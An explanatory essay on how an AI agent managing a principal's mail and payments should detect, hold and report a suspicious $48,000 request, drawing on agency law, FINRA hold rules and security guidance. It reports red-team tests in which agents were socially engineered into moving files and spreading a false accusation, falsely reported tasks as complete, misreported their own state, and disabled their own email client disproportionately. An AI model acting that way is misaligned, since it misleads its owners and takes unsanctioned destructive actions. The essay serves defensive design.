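The impostor may also notice if the agent is only pretending to cooperate. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that talked to 568 scammer accounts on social media. In most of the longer conversations, the scammer asked questions to test whether the target was real, and in 20% the scammer requested a selfie. Scammers who mentioned a cryptocurrency address or a Cash App account typically did so only after 70 or more messages. These scams build trust over weeks, so someone who wants a quick payment from Dana would probably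 give payment details sooner.

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model how a scammer's suspicion grows. Their scammer starts with a 30% probability that the other side is a baiter. A suspicious cue appears in 30% of a baiter's messages and 5% of a real victim's, so by Bayes' rule one such cue raises the probability to

0.30 × 0.30 / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 72%.

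In the simulation, pressing the scammer for account details raised the chance of a suspicious cue from 30% to about 52%. A baiter that pressed got the details in 22.9% of conversations, compared with 9.9% for a more cautious one. When the scammer was modestly better at spotting baiters, these rates fell to 9.7% and 9.4%. The probabilities are assumptions, so the exact results are weak evidence about real scammers, but they show why asking for more information can backfire.

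The baiter in the model works by deception, and it does better when it imitates a victim more closely. At one level of scammer skill, better imitation raised its success rate from 11.7% to 36.7%. The *Model Spec* prohibits deception by an agent unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it, and it lists vigilantism among the goals an assistant must not adopt. Permission to handle Dana's mail and prepare payments doesn't authorise deception or vigilantism.

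The research systems also had safeguards that Dana's agent lacks. Spokoyny and colleagues invented 37 people, none of whom matched a real person, had a human approve the first ten exchanges with each scammer, and got an ethics board to approve the deception. In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, a person reviewed every message before it went out. Dana's agent has her real mail and supplier list, so a careless answer could give an impostor details to use in the next attempt.

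False alarms are another problem. If the agent played along after every flag, most of the people it deceived would be genuine requesters. The real Dana could spend an afternoon answering her agent's pointless questions, believing the payment was on its way.

The agent can gain some time without lying to the requester, whoever that is. If new suppliers really do need a second approval, it can say so, add that this may take until tomorrow, and phone Dana while the requester waits. A delay won't necessarily drive an impostor away. In the study by Siadati and colleagues, the scam-baiting side took almost 11 hours on average to answer and still obtained hundreds of account details. But a delay does not protect Dana if the impostor already controls her account.

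An employer that wants to go further can explicitly authorise scam-baiting. Ideally, the baiting would start only after Dana has denied sending the request, and the agent would hand the conversation to a separate system with an invented persona, a human reviewer and no access to her files.

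## How should the agent warn its principal?

A refusal protects the $48,000, but Dana may not know that anyone asked for it. If an outsider sent the request, she can't warn her colleagues that someone is using her name. If someone has taken over her account, she can't start to recover it. Or she may have sent the request herself and believe the payment is on its way.

### The duty to inform

Human agents such as brokers, lawyers and employees have a legal duty to pass on news like this to the people they act for. In the United States, agency law comes largely from state courts, which treat the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of that law by the American Law Institute, as an authoritative guide. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, or has reason to know, the principal would want. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt,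 2026) presents the duty as an answer to information asymmetry, which arises because an agent often knows things the principal can't see, just as Dana's agent has read a request that she may not have.

The duty to inform Dana applies whoever sent the request. If an impostor sent it, she would want to know that someone had tried to take money in her name. If she sent it herself, a human agent would still have to tell her that they had not carried it out, because an agent who declines an instruction must inform the principal, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of the agent's own acts. That would cover the refusal, but the text doesn't mention what other people have attempted.

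### Does the duty carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent can't legally owe Dana this duty. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Software is not a person and can't consent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, adds that developers can program an AI agent to act "dutifully" without creating any legal duty. It argues that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service.

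The more practical dispute is whether the duty makes a good design rule. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to software, but use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They argue that developers can require software to inform its principal "with little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty. Their own proposals, however, concern a different kind of disclosure, which Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* describes as telling a third party, such as a seller, whom the agent is acting for.

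Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can reliably meet the duty, because it assumes that an agent knows what it knows. Language models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence, and the reasoning they write out may omit what led to the answer. They can also misreport their own state, as Ash did when it said that a record was gone while the names were still in its current conversation. Kolt considers the duty highly relevant to AI agents but accepts that it is unclear how to determine what such an agent "knows".

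These objections are weaker for a warning about an impostor than for most other reports. The warning consists mainly of a message, an account ID, a time and a payment status, which software can copy from its records without relying on the model's memory. The objections still apply to the agent's estimate of how likely fraud is, so the deployer should base that estimate on measured error rates where it can.

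Desai and Riedl are too optimistic that the model will recognise that a request is suspicious and that a human should deal with it. A developer can make the payment software notify Dana whenever the agent puts a payment on hold, and the model can't prevent that, but the model has to recognise the problem before it will hold the payment. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Level 2 agents can carry out well-defined tasks, but they don't recognise when a situation exceeds their competence and hand over to a person, as level 3 agents do.

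### Asking the stolen account

An agent that knows it should contact its principal can still ask the wrong account. Doug and Mira did this in the test mentioned earlier, when a researcher named Gabriele emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy. He said an impostor controlled his email and Discord accounts, and he asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" while he recovered the accounts.

Both agents refused. Mira noted the email's urgency, appeal to authority and request that she distrust established contacts, all typical of social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access or information). The agents then asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy's account replied "I am still me, your creator", and both treated this as definitive proof. They also compared notes, and one praised the other for catching the trick too, calling this "good redundancy".

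The email was indeed false, so the agents reached the right answer. But their check could not have told them so, because a thief in control of Andy's account would have given the same reply. Suppose that the agents had started with a 10% probability that someone had stolen the account. If Andy and a thief are both certain to answer "yes, it's me", Bayes' rule gives

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 10%.

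The reply doesn't change the probability. A phone call to Andy, like the call to Dana in the earlier example, would have been far more informative, because a thief who controls only his accounts can't answer his phone.

The agents' agreement also added no evidence, because both relied on the same Discord account and a thief who fooled one would fool the other. If they had used separate checks that each missed 20% of thefts and failed independently, only 4% of thefts would have gotten past both.

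In another case, Doug and Mira made their decisions separately and did help each other. A researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After Andy reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work on Discord. Doug saw that Mira had received the same requests and warned her that they looked like social engineering, and the two agreed to be more cautious. Doug's warning was useful to Mira because he had judged the requests for himself.

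Gabriele offered other evidence that he was Andy, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug rejected all of it, saying, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." That is a good reason to reject a photograph, which an impostor could copy or fake. But the agents offered no alternative, so if Andy really had lost his accounts, he could not have convinced his own agents, and they would have gone on obeying the thief.

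The agents needed a way to verify Andy's identity that he had chosen before the dispute. Doug could then have refused the photograph, told the sender that he would check another way, and contacted Andy through a channel on file. Doug's objection wouldn't apply to that channel, because the person making the claim hadn't picked it. Doug could have held risky requests from both the new address and Andy's usual accounts until he finished the check. Shapira and colleagues observe that agents often can't reach trusted people outside the platforms where they work, so a deployer has to provide the means in advance.

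### Choosing a separate channel

The agent can choose a channel by ruling out everything that someone in control of the account that sent the request could read, answer or change. If the $48,000 request came from Dana's work account, that excludes her work mailbox, any chat service with the same login, and her personal email if its password could be reset through the work mailbox. It also excludes any phone number in her online address book, since the impostor could have replaced it with their own.

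How well the remaining channels work depends on what else the impostor has.

| Channel | Impostor has only her work password | Impostor has hijacked her phone number | Impostor has her unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her work account, on any device | Fails | Works, unless a text message can reset the password | Fails if the phone is logged in |
| Call to a number on file | Works | Fails | Fails |
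| Second device with a separate login | Works | Works, unless a text message can reset that login | Works, unless the phone can open that login |
| Confirmation on a registered device | Works if she registered it before the takeover | Works if the check depends on the device, not the number | Fails if the phone is the registered device |
| Named trusted contact | Works | Works | Works, unless the impostor fools the contact |

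A phone call to a number on file is the obvious choice for most people. The deployer should store the number where neither Dana's account nor the agent can change it, and confirm any change through the old number. The main evidence that the agent has reached Dana is that it dialled the right number, so it shouldn't rely on recognising Dana's voice, which software can imitate. It also shouldn't leave the details on voicemail, because some office phone systems email a transcript to the mailbox that the impostor may be reading.

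A second device gives the agent a separate channel only if the agent contacts it through a different login that the principal's work account can't reset. If Dana's tablet is logged in to her work account, a warning sent to that account will reach both the tablet and the impostor, who can answer first.

A sign-in confirmation appears on a device that Dana registered earlier and asks her to approve or deny the sign-in. It can still work if her password is stolen, because it depends on the device. But the gap in the NIST standard described earlier could let an impostor with that password add their own device, so the agent should use only devices that Dana registered well before the first suspicious message. The prompt should show the payment's amount and recipient and ask whether she requested it. If it asks the usual question, "Are you trying to sign in?", Dana may approve because she is signing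 in at that moment, and the agent would learn nothing about the payment.

A trusted contact is slower but can help in the worst case, when Dana has lost her phone and all her accounts. She might name Omar, a colleague who works down the hall and has no access to her mailbox. The agent would ask Omar to find Dana in person, and he could vouch for her if she needed a new account. He shouldn't message her instead, because the impostor might answer. Omar should only be trusted to reach and identify Dana, so that someone who fools him still can't get a payment approved.

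Reaching Dana through a contact also reveals some of her business to that person. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency includes a duty not to use or communicate a principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. Warning Dana serves her purposes, but Omar still doesn't need to know the amount or the supplier. The agent can tell him that it urgently needs to speak to Dana and can't rely on her usual accounts.

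The deployer should test these channels when setting up the agent and periodically afterward. Dana also needs to know which number or app the agent will use, since criminals send fake security warnings too. If nobody answers on any channel, the agent has to decide how long to keep the payment on hold and what else it may do without her.

### What the warning should contain

Dana needs enough information to recognise the request or deny it. The warning should tell her what the requester asked for, when and through which account, and what the agent has done about it. It should also give the agent's estimate of how likely fraud is and tell her what she can do now. If the request came from her work account, a text message to the phone on file could read:

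> Did you, or someone you authorised, ask for a $48,000 payment? At 10:42 this morning, I received an email from your work account asking me to pay that amount to a new supplier, at a bank account ending 4417. I have not paid it, and it is on hold in the payment system. The login came from a device I have no record of, and the email gave no purchase order number. About 9 in 100 requests that I flag like this are fake, so this one may well be genuine. Please reply YES if you know about it. If you don't, please reply NO and call the IT help desk on the number printed on your staff card. Please don't discuss this by work email until we have settled it.

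The message opens with a question because the agent doesn't yet know the answer. "Someone you authorised" gives Dana a chance to remember that she asked her assistant to send the request, before anyone accuses him of fraud. The time and the partial account number help her match the request to something she did. If she was using a new laptop at 10:42, she can explain the unfamiliar device straight away.

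The agent should check the payment system before it tells Dana "I have not paid it." Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had completed a task when the system's state showed otherwise. If the agent tried to stop a payment and can't confirm that the payment was stopped, it should say so in the warning, because Dana may still have time to call the bank.

The 9 in 100 figure comes from the error rates in the earlier example, not from the model's own sense of certainty. Without the figure, Dana might assume that a warning means the agent has caught a thief. If the deployer has no error rates, the agent should describe the evidence and admit that it doesn't know how likely fraud is, rather than invent a percentage.

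The message has no link and doesn't ask for a password, so it doesn't train Dana to trust messages that do. A YES from her would confirm only that she knows about the request, and the payment would still need its usual approval. If she replies NO, fraud becomes much more likely, and the agent can send a firmer second message. It should ask her to change her password from a device she trusts and check the account for unfamiliar devices and forwarding rules.

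Mira came close to writing a good warning when she asked Andy about the file requests. She named the researcher, said that Doug had refused and she had complied, and asked whether she should be more like Doug. This showed Andy that the agents disagreed and gave him a specific question to answer. But Mira sent the message over Discord, which would have been the wrong channel if someone had taken over Andy's account.

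A warning can also do damage if it goes to the wrong people. After the main study, a researcher posing as Ash's owner falsely told Ash that a named man was trying to harm the owner, and asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full list of contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Dana's agent should tell her what it observed and let her or the security team decide whether anyone else needs to know.

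### Immediate warnings and daily summaries

Dana can't answer a question from her agent every ten minutes. Kolt cites legal scholars who note that asking for clarification takes up the principal's time and can undermine the point of having an agent. Frequent warnings also lose their effect, for the same reasons that overloaded security teams miss real attacks. Some warnings can wait for a daily summary.

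Whether a warning can wait depends mostly on how much harm the delay could do, and less on how sure the agent is. Suppose interrupting Dana costs her $5 in time and attention. There is only an 8.7% chance that an impostor sent the request from her account, but an impostor could use the account all day. If waiting for the summary would let the impostor steal another $1,000, an immediate warning saves $87 on average, compared with the $5 cost of interrupting her. It also helps in the other 91% of cases, where Dana sent the request and is waiting for the payment to go through.

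Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that an outsider wrote to it from an unknown account, and it has already refused the request. If a day's delay would cost Dana only $1, an immediate warning saves an expected 99 cents and isn't worth the interruption. The summary can cover a dozen of these attempts in one line, such as "I refused 12 payment requests that used your name, from four unknown accounts." The agent should still tell her at once if the outsider may be writing to her colleagues too, because one of them might pay.

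The deployer must also make sure warnings arrive on time. An immediate warning should go out as soon as the agent holds the payment. If it has to wait for a check that runs every half hour, as in OpenClaw's default settings, it will be 15 minutes late on average. A summary sent every 24 hours adds an average delay of 12 hours. Scheduled tasks can also fail to run, as they often did for Shapira and colleagues, so the summary should arrive even when there is nothing to report. Dana can then tell a quiet day from a broken system. The summary should also go through a separate channel, because an impostor who could read it would learn which attempts the agent had caught.

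Dana may want fewer warnings than her agent would send by default, and that should mostly be her decision. Similarly, under agency law, an agent seeking consent to a conflict of interest need not disclose facts that the principal has said they don't wish to know. But the agent should confirm any request for fewer warnings through a separate channel. Otherwise, an impostor could take over Dana's account, switch off the warnings and then ask for the money.

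## What may the agent do without its principal's approval?

A warning leaves the decision to Dana. But the agent may have to act before she answers, or her answer may seem unwise.

Dana has a strong claim to decide how the agent responds. A lock stops her work, an alert lets other people see her mail, and an accusation could ruin her relationship with her assistant. She also knows things the agent doesn't, such as whether she asked him to send the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader argument for leaving such decisions to people. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An agent that overrode Dana for her own good would likewise replace her judgement with its developer's.

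Dana's claim is stronger for some things than for others. A private person's account and money are usually their own, but the $48,000 belongs to Dana's employer. She can let her assistant answer her mail, if company rules allow it, but she can't exempt a payment from the company's approval process.

An agent has reason to act at once when a loss could be permanent. If a thief is emptying Dana's account while she is on a flight, the money may be gone for good by the time she lands. Holding a payment usually leaves the decision to her, because she can still pay or cancel later. But if the agent files a police report, she can no longer decide whether to involve the police. The agent therefore has the best case for acting without her approval when waiting would make a loss permanent and its own action is easy to undo.

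### Scope and side effects

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy, including the goals it may pursue, the side effects they accept, such as money spent, and when it must stop and ask. An agent that needs a wider scope must ask for it, even when acting alone seems best for the user, and only the original user or developer can grant it.

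Suppose Dana's agent has authority to read her mail, prepare payments and phone her with questions. It may hold the $48,000 payment, because that only leaves its own task unfinished. It must not cancel a transfer that someone else has started, even if its tools allow it. It also needs advance permission to contact Omar. The *Model Spec* has a similar example, in which an assistant may suggest what a user could say to a peer they are having trouble with, but must never message the peer on its own initiative.

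Within its scope, the agent should keep side effects small and in proportion to its goal. It should prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. Holding a payment is better than locking Dana's account, because the agent can release the payment but Dana may need the help desk to get back in. The agent should also consider disruption to other people, such as a supplier waiting for the money. OpenAI treats these as considerations to balance against goals such as finishing quickly, so they are less rigid than the rule on scope.

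If the source of an instruction is unclear, the agent should ask the user before doing anything potentially harmful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point this out and wait for confirmation. Dana's agent doubts the user rather than a web page, so it has to ask through a separate channel.

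Every scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If Dana's agent reaches that limit during an incident, the suspicious payment must stay on hold, so the payment system, not the agent, should enforce the hold.

OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects in September 2025. It lists no changes to them in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 versions, although the August version contains small changes that the notes don't describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, and Dana's agent may run on another company's model. Her employer should therefore also enforce the agent's scope through software permissions.

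### The agent that disabled its own email

The agent mentioned earlier broke most of these principles when it disabled its whole email client because it had no tool for deleting an email. Shapira and colleagues call the case "Disproportionate Response".

The agent gave up all use of its email just to protect a secret. That may have been hard to undo, because the agents had needed a lot of human help to set up email. Disabling it could also have stopped the agent from receiving a correction. The researchers had set no limits on the agents' tools that would have prevented this. The agent would have done better to tell its owner that it couldn't delete the email and ask what to do.

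Dana's agent could make a similar mistake by disconnecting itself from her mailbox when it suspects a takeover. The thief would still have access, but the agent could no longer see what the thief was sending.

### How US brokers hold suspicious payments

Brokers face a similar problem when a customer seems about to lose money to a fraudster or a relative. Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit that regulates US brokerage firms, lets them pause the payment. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes an impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests.

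FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must report the hold and the reason for it to everyone with authority over the account and to any trusted contact the customer has named. It need not tell anyone it can't reach or reasonably suspects of the exploitation.

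The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also notified a state regulator, another competent agency or a court. The maximum is 55 business days, unless an authority or court changes it. The rule is a safe harbour, so a firm that places a hold under it does not breach certain other FINRA rules, but firms are not required to place holds.

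A newer proposal is closer to Dana's case. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve Rule 2166, which would allow a delay of up to 10 business days for suspected fraud, including account takeovers, against customers of any age. FINRA first suggested five days, but firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate and reach the customer. The proposal would also raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 to 145 business days.

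Longer holds have drawbacks. FINRA accepts in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* that some customers may feel a delay restricts their autonomy more than it protects them. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) quotes Chris Iacovella, the head of an industry group, who wants firms to act on warning signs but objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong.

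Dana's employer could adapt the terms of Rule 2165 like this:

| Rule 2165 | A version for Dana's agent |
|---|---|
| The firm needs a reasonable belief that exploitation is involved | The probability of an impostor must exceed the threshold for a hold |
| The firm holds a particular withdrawal or trade | The agent holds only the suspicious payment |
| The firm gives notice within two business days, but not to suspects | The agent phones Dana at once and avoids anyone it suspects |
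| The firm starts a review immediately | The agent asks a person to investigate if it can't reach Dana |
| The hold expires, and each extension has further conditions | The hold lasts until the next business day, and only a person can extend it |

FINRA lets brokers count an email or a voicemail as notice, but the agent should count a notice only if it reaches Dana through a separate channel.

Brokers also let only supervisory, compliance or legal staff decide to place a hold. Dana's agent has to act faster than that, so her employer could let it start a short hold but have a person decide whether to extend it.

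When the hold expires, the agent should cancel the request instead of paying automatically. Otherwise, an impostor would only have to wait. Dana can submit the request again if it was genuine.

### When Dana does not answer

The agent learns very little from silence, so the probability of an impostor stays at 8.7% in the earlier example. Suppose that paying a genuine bill late costs $500 a day. The request has a 91% chance of being genuine, so each day of waiting costs about $457 on average. Paying without an answer loses about $4,170 on average. Waiting up to nine days is therefore worthwhile, provided the agent gets an answer at the end.

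A colleague with authority over payments can probably give approval much sooner. A private person may have no such colleague, and their trusted contact can only help find them. A trusted contact at a brokerage firm also has no power to make decisions about the account. FINRA cites a survey in which only 42% of investors had named a trusted contact, and 81% of those who hadn't couldn't remember being asked for one. A deployer should therefore ask for a contact when setting up the agent.

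The decision is harder if money is already leaving the account and the agent has no authority to lock it. Under the *Model Spec*, the agent must not lock the account, even when locking it immediately would save money on average. It can only keep trying to reach the people it is allowed to contact. A human assistant would probably phone the bank and explain later, and most employers would be grateful.

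So following the strict rule can lead to large losses. But if an agent may exceed its limits in an emergency, anyone who can fake an emergency can make it exceed them. Dana's employer can prevent much of the loss by authorising a limited emergency measure in advance.

### When Dana says to ignore it

Suppose an agent is told to ignore a warning that a payment request from its principal, Dana, may be fake. The agent first needs to confirm that Dana gave this instruction, and a message from the account under suspicion can't confirm that. If she gives the instruction when the agent calls her number on file, the agent still has to find out what she means. She may have sent the request and want the payment to go ahead, or she may not have sent it but be too busy to deal with it. In the second case, the agent should cancel the payment.

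If Dana confirms the request, the agent may point out the strongest evidence against it, such as the login from an unfamiliar device. The *Model Spec* compares an assistant to a conscientious employee who can politely push back but respects the user's final decision. Once Dana has heard the concern, the agent should submit the payment for the usual approval. Her confirmation covers only this request, so the agent should still warn her about the next suspicious one.

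Dana may also have sent the request because a fake supplier deceived her. The proposed Rule 2166 also covers this kind of fraud, and FINRA wants firms to use the delay to talk to customers away from the fraudster and persuade them not to go ahead. Dana's agent can explain its concern, but it shouldn't delay an instruction she has confirmed unless her employer has told it to. An employer might reasonably require a second opinion on large payments to new suppliers.

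### When the suspect is a spouse or an assistant

If the agent suspects someone close to Dana, a false alarm can do more harm than a late payment. The agent should report what it observed, such as "The request came from your assistant's laptop at 10:42," and let her interpret it. It should not make an accusation like "Your assistant tried to steal $48,000," because he may only have been doing what she asked.

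The agent shouldn't question the assistant or search his messages for proof, because permission to prepare payments doesn't cover investigating a colleague. Dana or her employer should decide whether to investigate. If the assistant had permission to answer her mail but not to add suppliers, she may only want to explain the limit to him.

The agent also has to choose a channel the suspect can't use. An assistant may answer Dana's office phone, and a spouse may know the passcode to her mobile. Brokers can leave a suspect out of their notices even if that person is the customer's trusted contact. Dana's agent should likewise leave Omar out if he is the suspect.

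A spouse may jointly own the bank account and have their own right to make payments. The agent should check this before treating their request as false. If a controlling partner sees a warning, it could put the principal in danger, so the principal should choose the channel and wording for warnings when setting up the agent.

### When an attacker wants a lockout

An attacker could send a clumsy fake request in Dana's name just to make the agent lock her account. Phoning her first may not prevent this. Dana will truthfully say she didn't send the request, so the agent will be nearly certain it is fake. But if the request came from an outside account, her denial is no evidence that anyone else controls her account. Locking it would hurt her without stopping the attacker.

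The 10% threshold for locking Dana's account applies to the probability that someone has taken it over, and an outsider can impersonate her without doing that. Before locking the account, the agent therefore needs evidence of a takeover, such as a successful login from a device she doesn't recognise. Failed logins aren't enough, because anyone who knows her username can cause them. The agent also needs to check any message in her name that says "I've been hacked, lock my account".

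A narrower restriction would do less harm if someone triggered the alarm deliberately. FINRA lets a firm restrict a whole account only if legitimate payments, such as regular bills, still go through. Dana's agent could block payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details, but still allow her access to her mail and payments to her usual suppliers.

Suppose this block costs $200 in a false alarm, compared with $5,000 for a full lock, and prevents half of the $45,000 in further theft. Its threshold is then

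200 / (200 + 22,500) = 0.9%.

At a takeover probability of 8.7%, the block would save about $1,800 on average, even before Dana answers the phone, while the full lock would lose money. An attacker who triggered the block on purpose would cause only a small delay.

### A written policy for Dana's agent

Dana and her employer can settle most of these questions before an incident. Their policy might read:

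If the agent suspects that a payment request in Dana's name is false, it holds that payment but continues to pay known suppliers whose bank details have not changed. It phones Dana at once on the number that IT keeps on file. If she does not answer, it tries again after 15 minutes, then asks Omar to find her without telling him the amount or the supplier. It skips any contact it suspects. If the agent has not reached Dana within two hours, it passes the request to the financial controller. If nobody has approved or extended the hold by the end of the next business day, it cancels the request and tells Dana. It never pays just because a hold has run out. If a suspicious request follows a successful login to Dana's account from an unregistered device, the agent may block payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details for four hours, and it tells the IT help desk at once. Only the help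 desk may extend the block or lock the account. If Dana confirms the request by phone, the agent sends the payment for its usual approval. If she tells the agent to ignore the matter without confirming the request, it cancels the payment. Dana's assistant may answer her mail but may not add suppliers, and the agent does not question or accuse him or search his messages. The agent makes no reports outside the company. Dana and IT must both approve any change to this policy in person.

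The fourth clause lets the agent act before it reaches Dana, but only by imposing a block that does little harm if the alarm is false. The seventh clause is consistent with the *Model Spec*, which forbids an assistant from enforcing the law on its own. The last clause is included because an impostor who could change the policy could give the agent permission to pay.

Software can enforce some of these rules. The *Model Spec* suggests recording an agent's scope in a form with fields for allowed tools, a cutoff time, a maximum cost, limits on each tool, and other details. The four-hour limit could go in the time field, and the payment system could reject any attempt by the agent to lock an account. The rule about the assistant would have to go under other details, because the software can't easily tell a factual report from an accusation.

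## When should the agent alert an organisation's security team?

Dana can cancel a payment and change her own password, but she can't see whether the impostor has written to her colleagues. Her employer's security team can search every mailbox for the same sender or bank account. It can also end sessions on devices Dana has never seen, revoke access tokens at other services, and lock her account if someone has shut her out. Most of this requires administrator rights that neither Dana nor her agent should have.

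The agent should therefore alert the team when the danger probably extends beyond the payment it has already stopped. Her employer could include these rules in the agent's scope of autonomy:

| Situation | When to alert the security team |
|---|---|
| Dana denies a request that came from her own account | At once, because someone else probably controls the account |
| Money is already leaving, or the agent finds that it has obeyed an impostor | At once, without waiting for Dana |
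| An outsider used Dana's name from an unknown account | The same day, or sooner if colleagues may have received the same request |
| Dana doesn't answer, and nothing else points to a takeover | Not yet: the financial controller decides about the payment |
| Dana confirms the request | No alert |

The agent normally phones Dana first because her answer removes most of the false alarms. In the earlier example, she confirmed 991 of the 1,094 flagged requests, two of them wrongly. If an analyst spent an hour, worth $100, investigating each of those 991, the investigations would cost $99,100 and prevent at most $90,000 of further theft. The analyst would probably phone Dana first too, and get the same answer. Alerting the team to every flag could save money if each investigation cost less than about $91, but only if the analyst could catch the two requests that Dana confirmed by mistake.

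### What happens when employees report

There is little evidence on agents alerting security teams, but some on people doing so. In April 2024, an employee of LastPass, a password manager company, received calls, texts and at least one voicemail on WhatsApp from someone posing as the company's chief executive. The voicemail used an AI-generated imitation of his voice. Kosak (2024), in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee*, explains that the employee was suspicious of the unusual channel and the forced urgency, so they ignored the messages and told the security team.

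Ignoring the messages was enough to protect LastPass from that attempt. Reporting them also allowed the security team to warn other staff, and the company shared the details with other security firms. An agent therefore has good reason to report an outsider's attempt even after refusing it. This is only one case, though, and companies are more likely to publicise attacks that failed.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study of 14,773 employees at a company of more than 56,000 people. The company sent them simulated phishing emails and gave them a button for reporting suspicious ones. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these results, the paper estimates that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report the email, and the first report would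 probably come within five minutes.

On average, 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. These figures probably include the simulated emails. Employees also reported 7,191 other emails, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or newsletters. Only about 18% were worse than spam. By comparison, about 90% of the agent's alerts would be correct if it sent them only after Dana's denial.

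The company coped with the inaccurate reports because an automatic filter checked them first. People had to decide only 689 cases, or about 1.5 a day, and they overruled the filter in 50 of them. A filter like this would be less useful for the $48,000 request, which came from Dana's real account and may contain no malicious link or attachment.

Reports also helped find other targets. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar incoming messages and found 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails, or about 31 for every report. A fraud designed for one finance director may involve no similar messages, but the agent can't know that from her mailbox alone.

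People rarely reported their own mistakes. Among participants who fell for a simulated email and weren't told it was a test, only 6% reported it straight away. An agent could do better if the software around it automatically sent an alert whenever someone denied authorising a payment the agent had already made.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the $48,000 request arrives from Dana's work account at 10:42, after a successful login from an unregistered device. Under the policy described earlier, the agent holds the payment, blocks payments to new suppliers for four hours and tells the IT help desk about the block. It then phones Dana, who says she knows nothing about the request. The agent sends the security team this alert:

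> I suspect someone has taken over Dana's work account. At 10:42, someone used it to ask me to pay $48,000 to a new supplier's bank account ending 4417. The login came from a device I have no record of. At 10:49, I phoned Dana on the number IT keeps on file, and she said she knew nothing about the request. About 90 in 100 requests that I flag and she denies are fake. The payment is on hold, and I have blocked payments to new suppliers until 14:45. I have not locked her account or ended any sessions. Please check whether anyone else has received the same bank details, and please don't contact Dana by work email.

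NIST's current guidance for security teams is Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It is voluntary for private companies. It no longer gives detailed instructions, because they vary too much between organisations and change too often, so the details below are only one way to apply it.

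**Triage.** An analyst first verifies that an incident occurred and estimates how serious and urgent it is. She checks the login records herself, since the agent may have misread them. A successful login by a stranger counts as an incident even though no money has moved, because NIST's definition includes an imminent threat to information or systems. She classifies it as an account takeover. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, so she puts it ahead of older alerts that can wait.

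**Scope.** She then looks for signs of the same attack on other potential targets. According to the guidance, if a team skips this step, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed. She searches for the account ending 4417 and finds that a colleague in another office has scheduled a payment to it for three o'clock. She stops that payment, which neither Dana nor her agent could have found.

**Containment.** The team could let the impostor continue for a while to learn more about them. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing that benefit against the need to recover quickly, and consulting the legal department before diverting an attacker into a monitored environment. In this case, the impostor is after money and has already reached a second employee, so the analyst ends all of Dana's sessions, revokes her access tokens and locks the account.

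During eradication, the analyst checks whether the impostor left a way back in. The analyst finds a rule that forwards Dana's mail to an outside address and a security key that Dana never registered, and removes both because a new password alone would leave them in place.

Recovery begins when Dana comes to the help desk in person for new credentials. The security team compares her suppliers' bank details with a copy from before the takeover and checks the agent's memory for instructions the impostor may have planted. The team then restores her access, watches the account for further trouble and writes a report on what happened.

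The team should also tell the agent's deployer whether the alert was right. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received positive feedback later reported more emails. The deployer would instead use feedback to replace guesses about the agent's error rates with real figures.

### How much should happen automatically?

An analyst may take an hour to reach the alert, and a thief can do a lot in that time. Automation is faster, but it also carries out mistakes faster. In its enterprise guide, OpenAI advises companies to limit automated responses to clearly bounded containment steps that they have approved in advance. People should judge material or ambiguous incidents.

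The four-hour block on new suppliers meets this test because it covers one kind of payment and ends at a fixed time. A full lock on Dana's account is harder to justify as an automatic step. Nelson and colleagues are more open to automation and suggest that companies consider letting outside providers contain some attacks. But their examples are mostly technical problems such as malware and floods of network traffic. Software can often recognise malware, but it can't check what Dana told her assistant in person.

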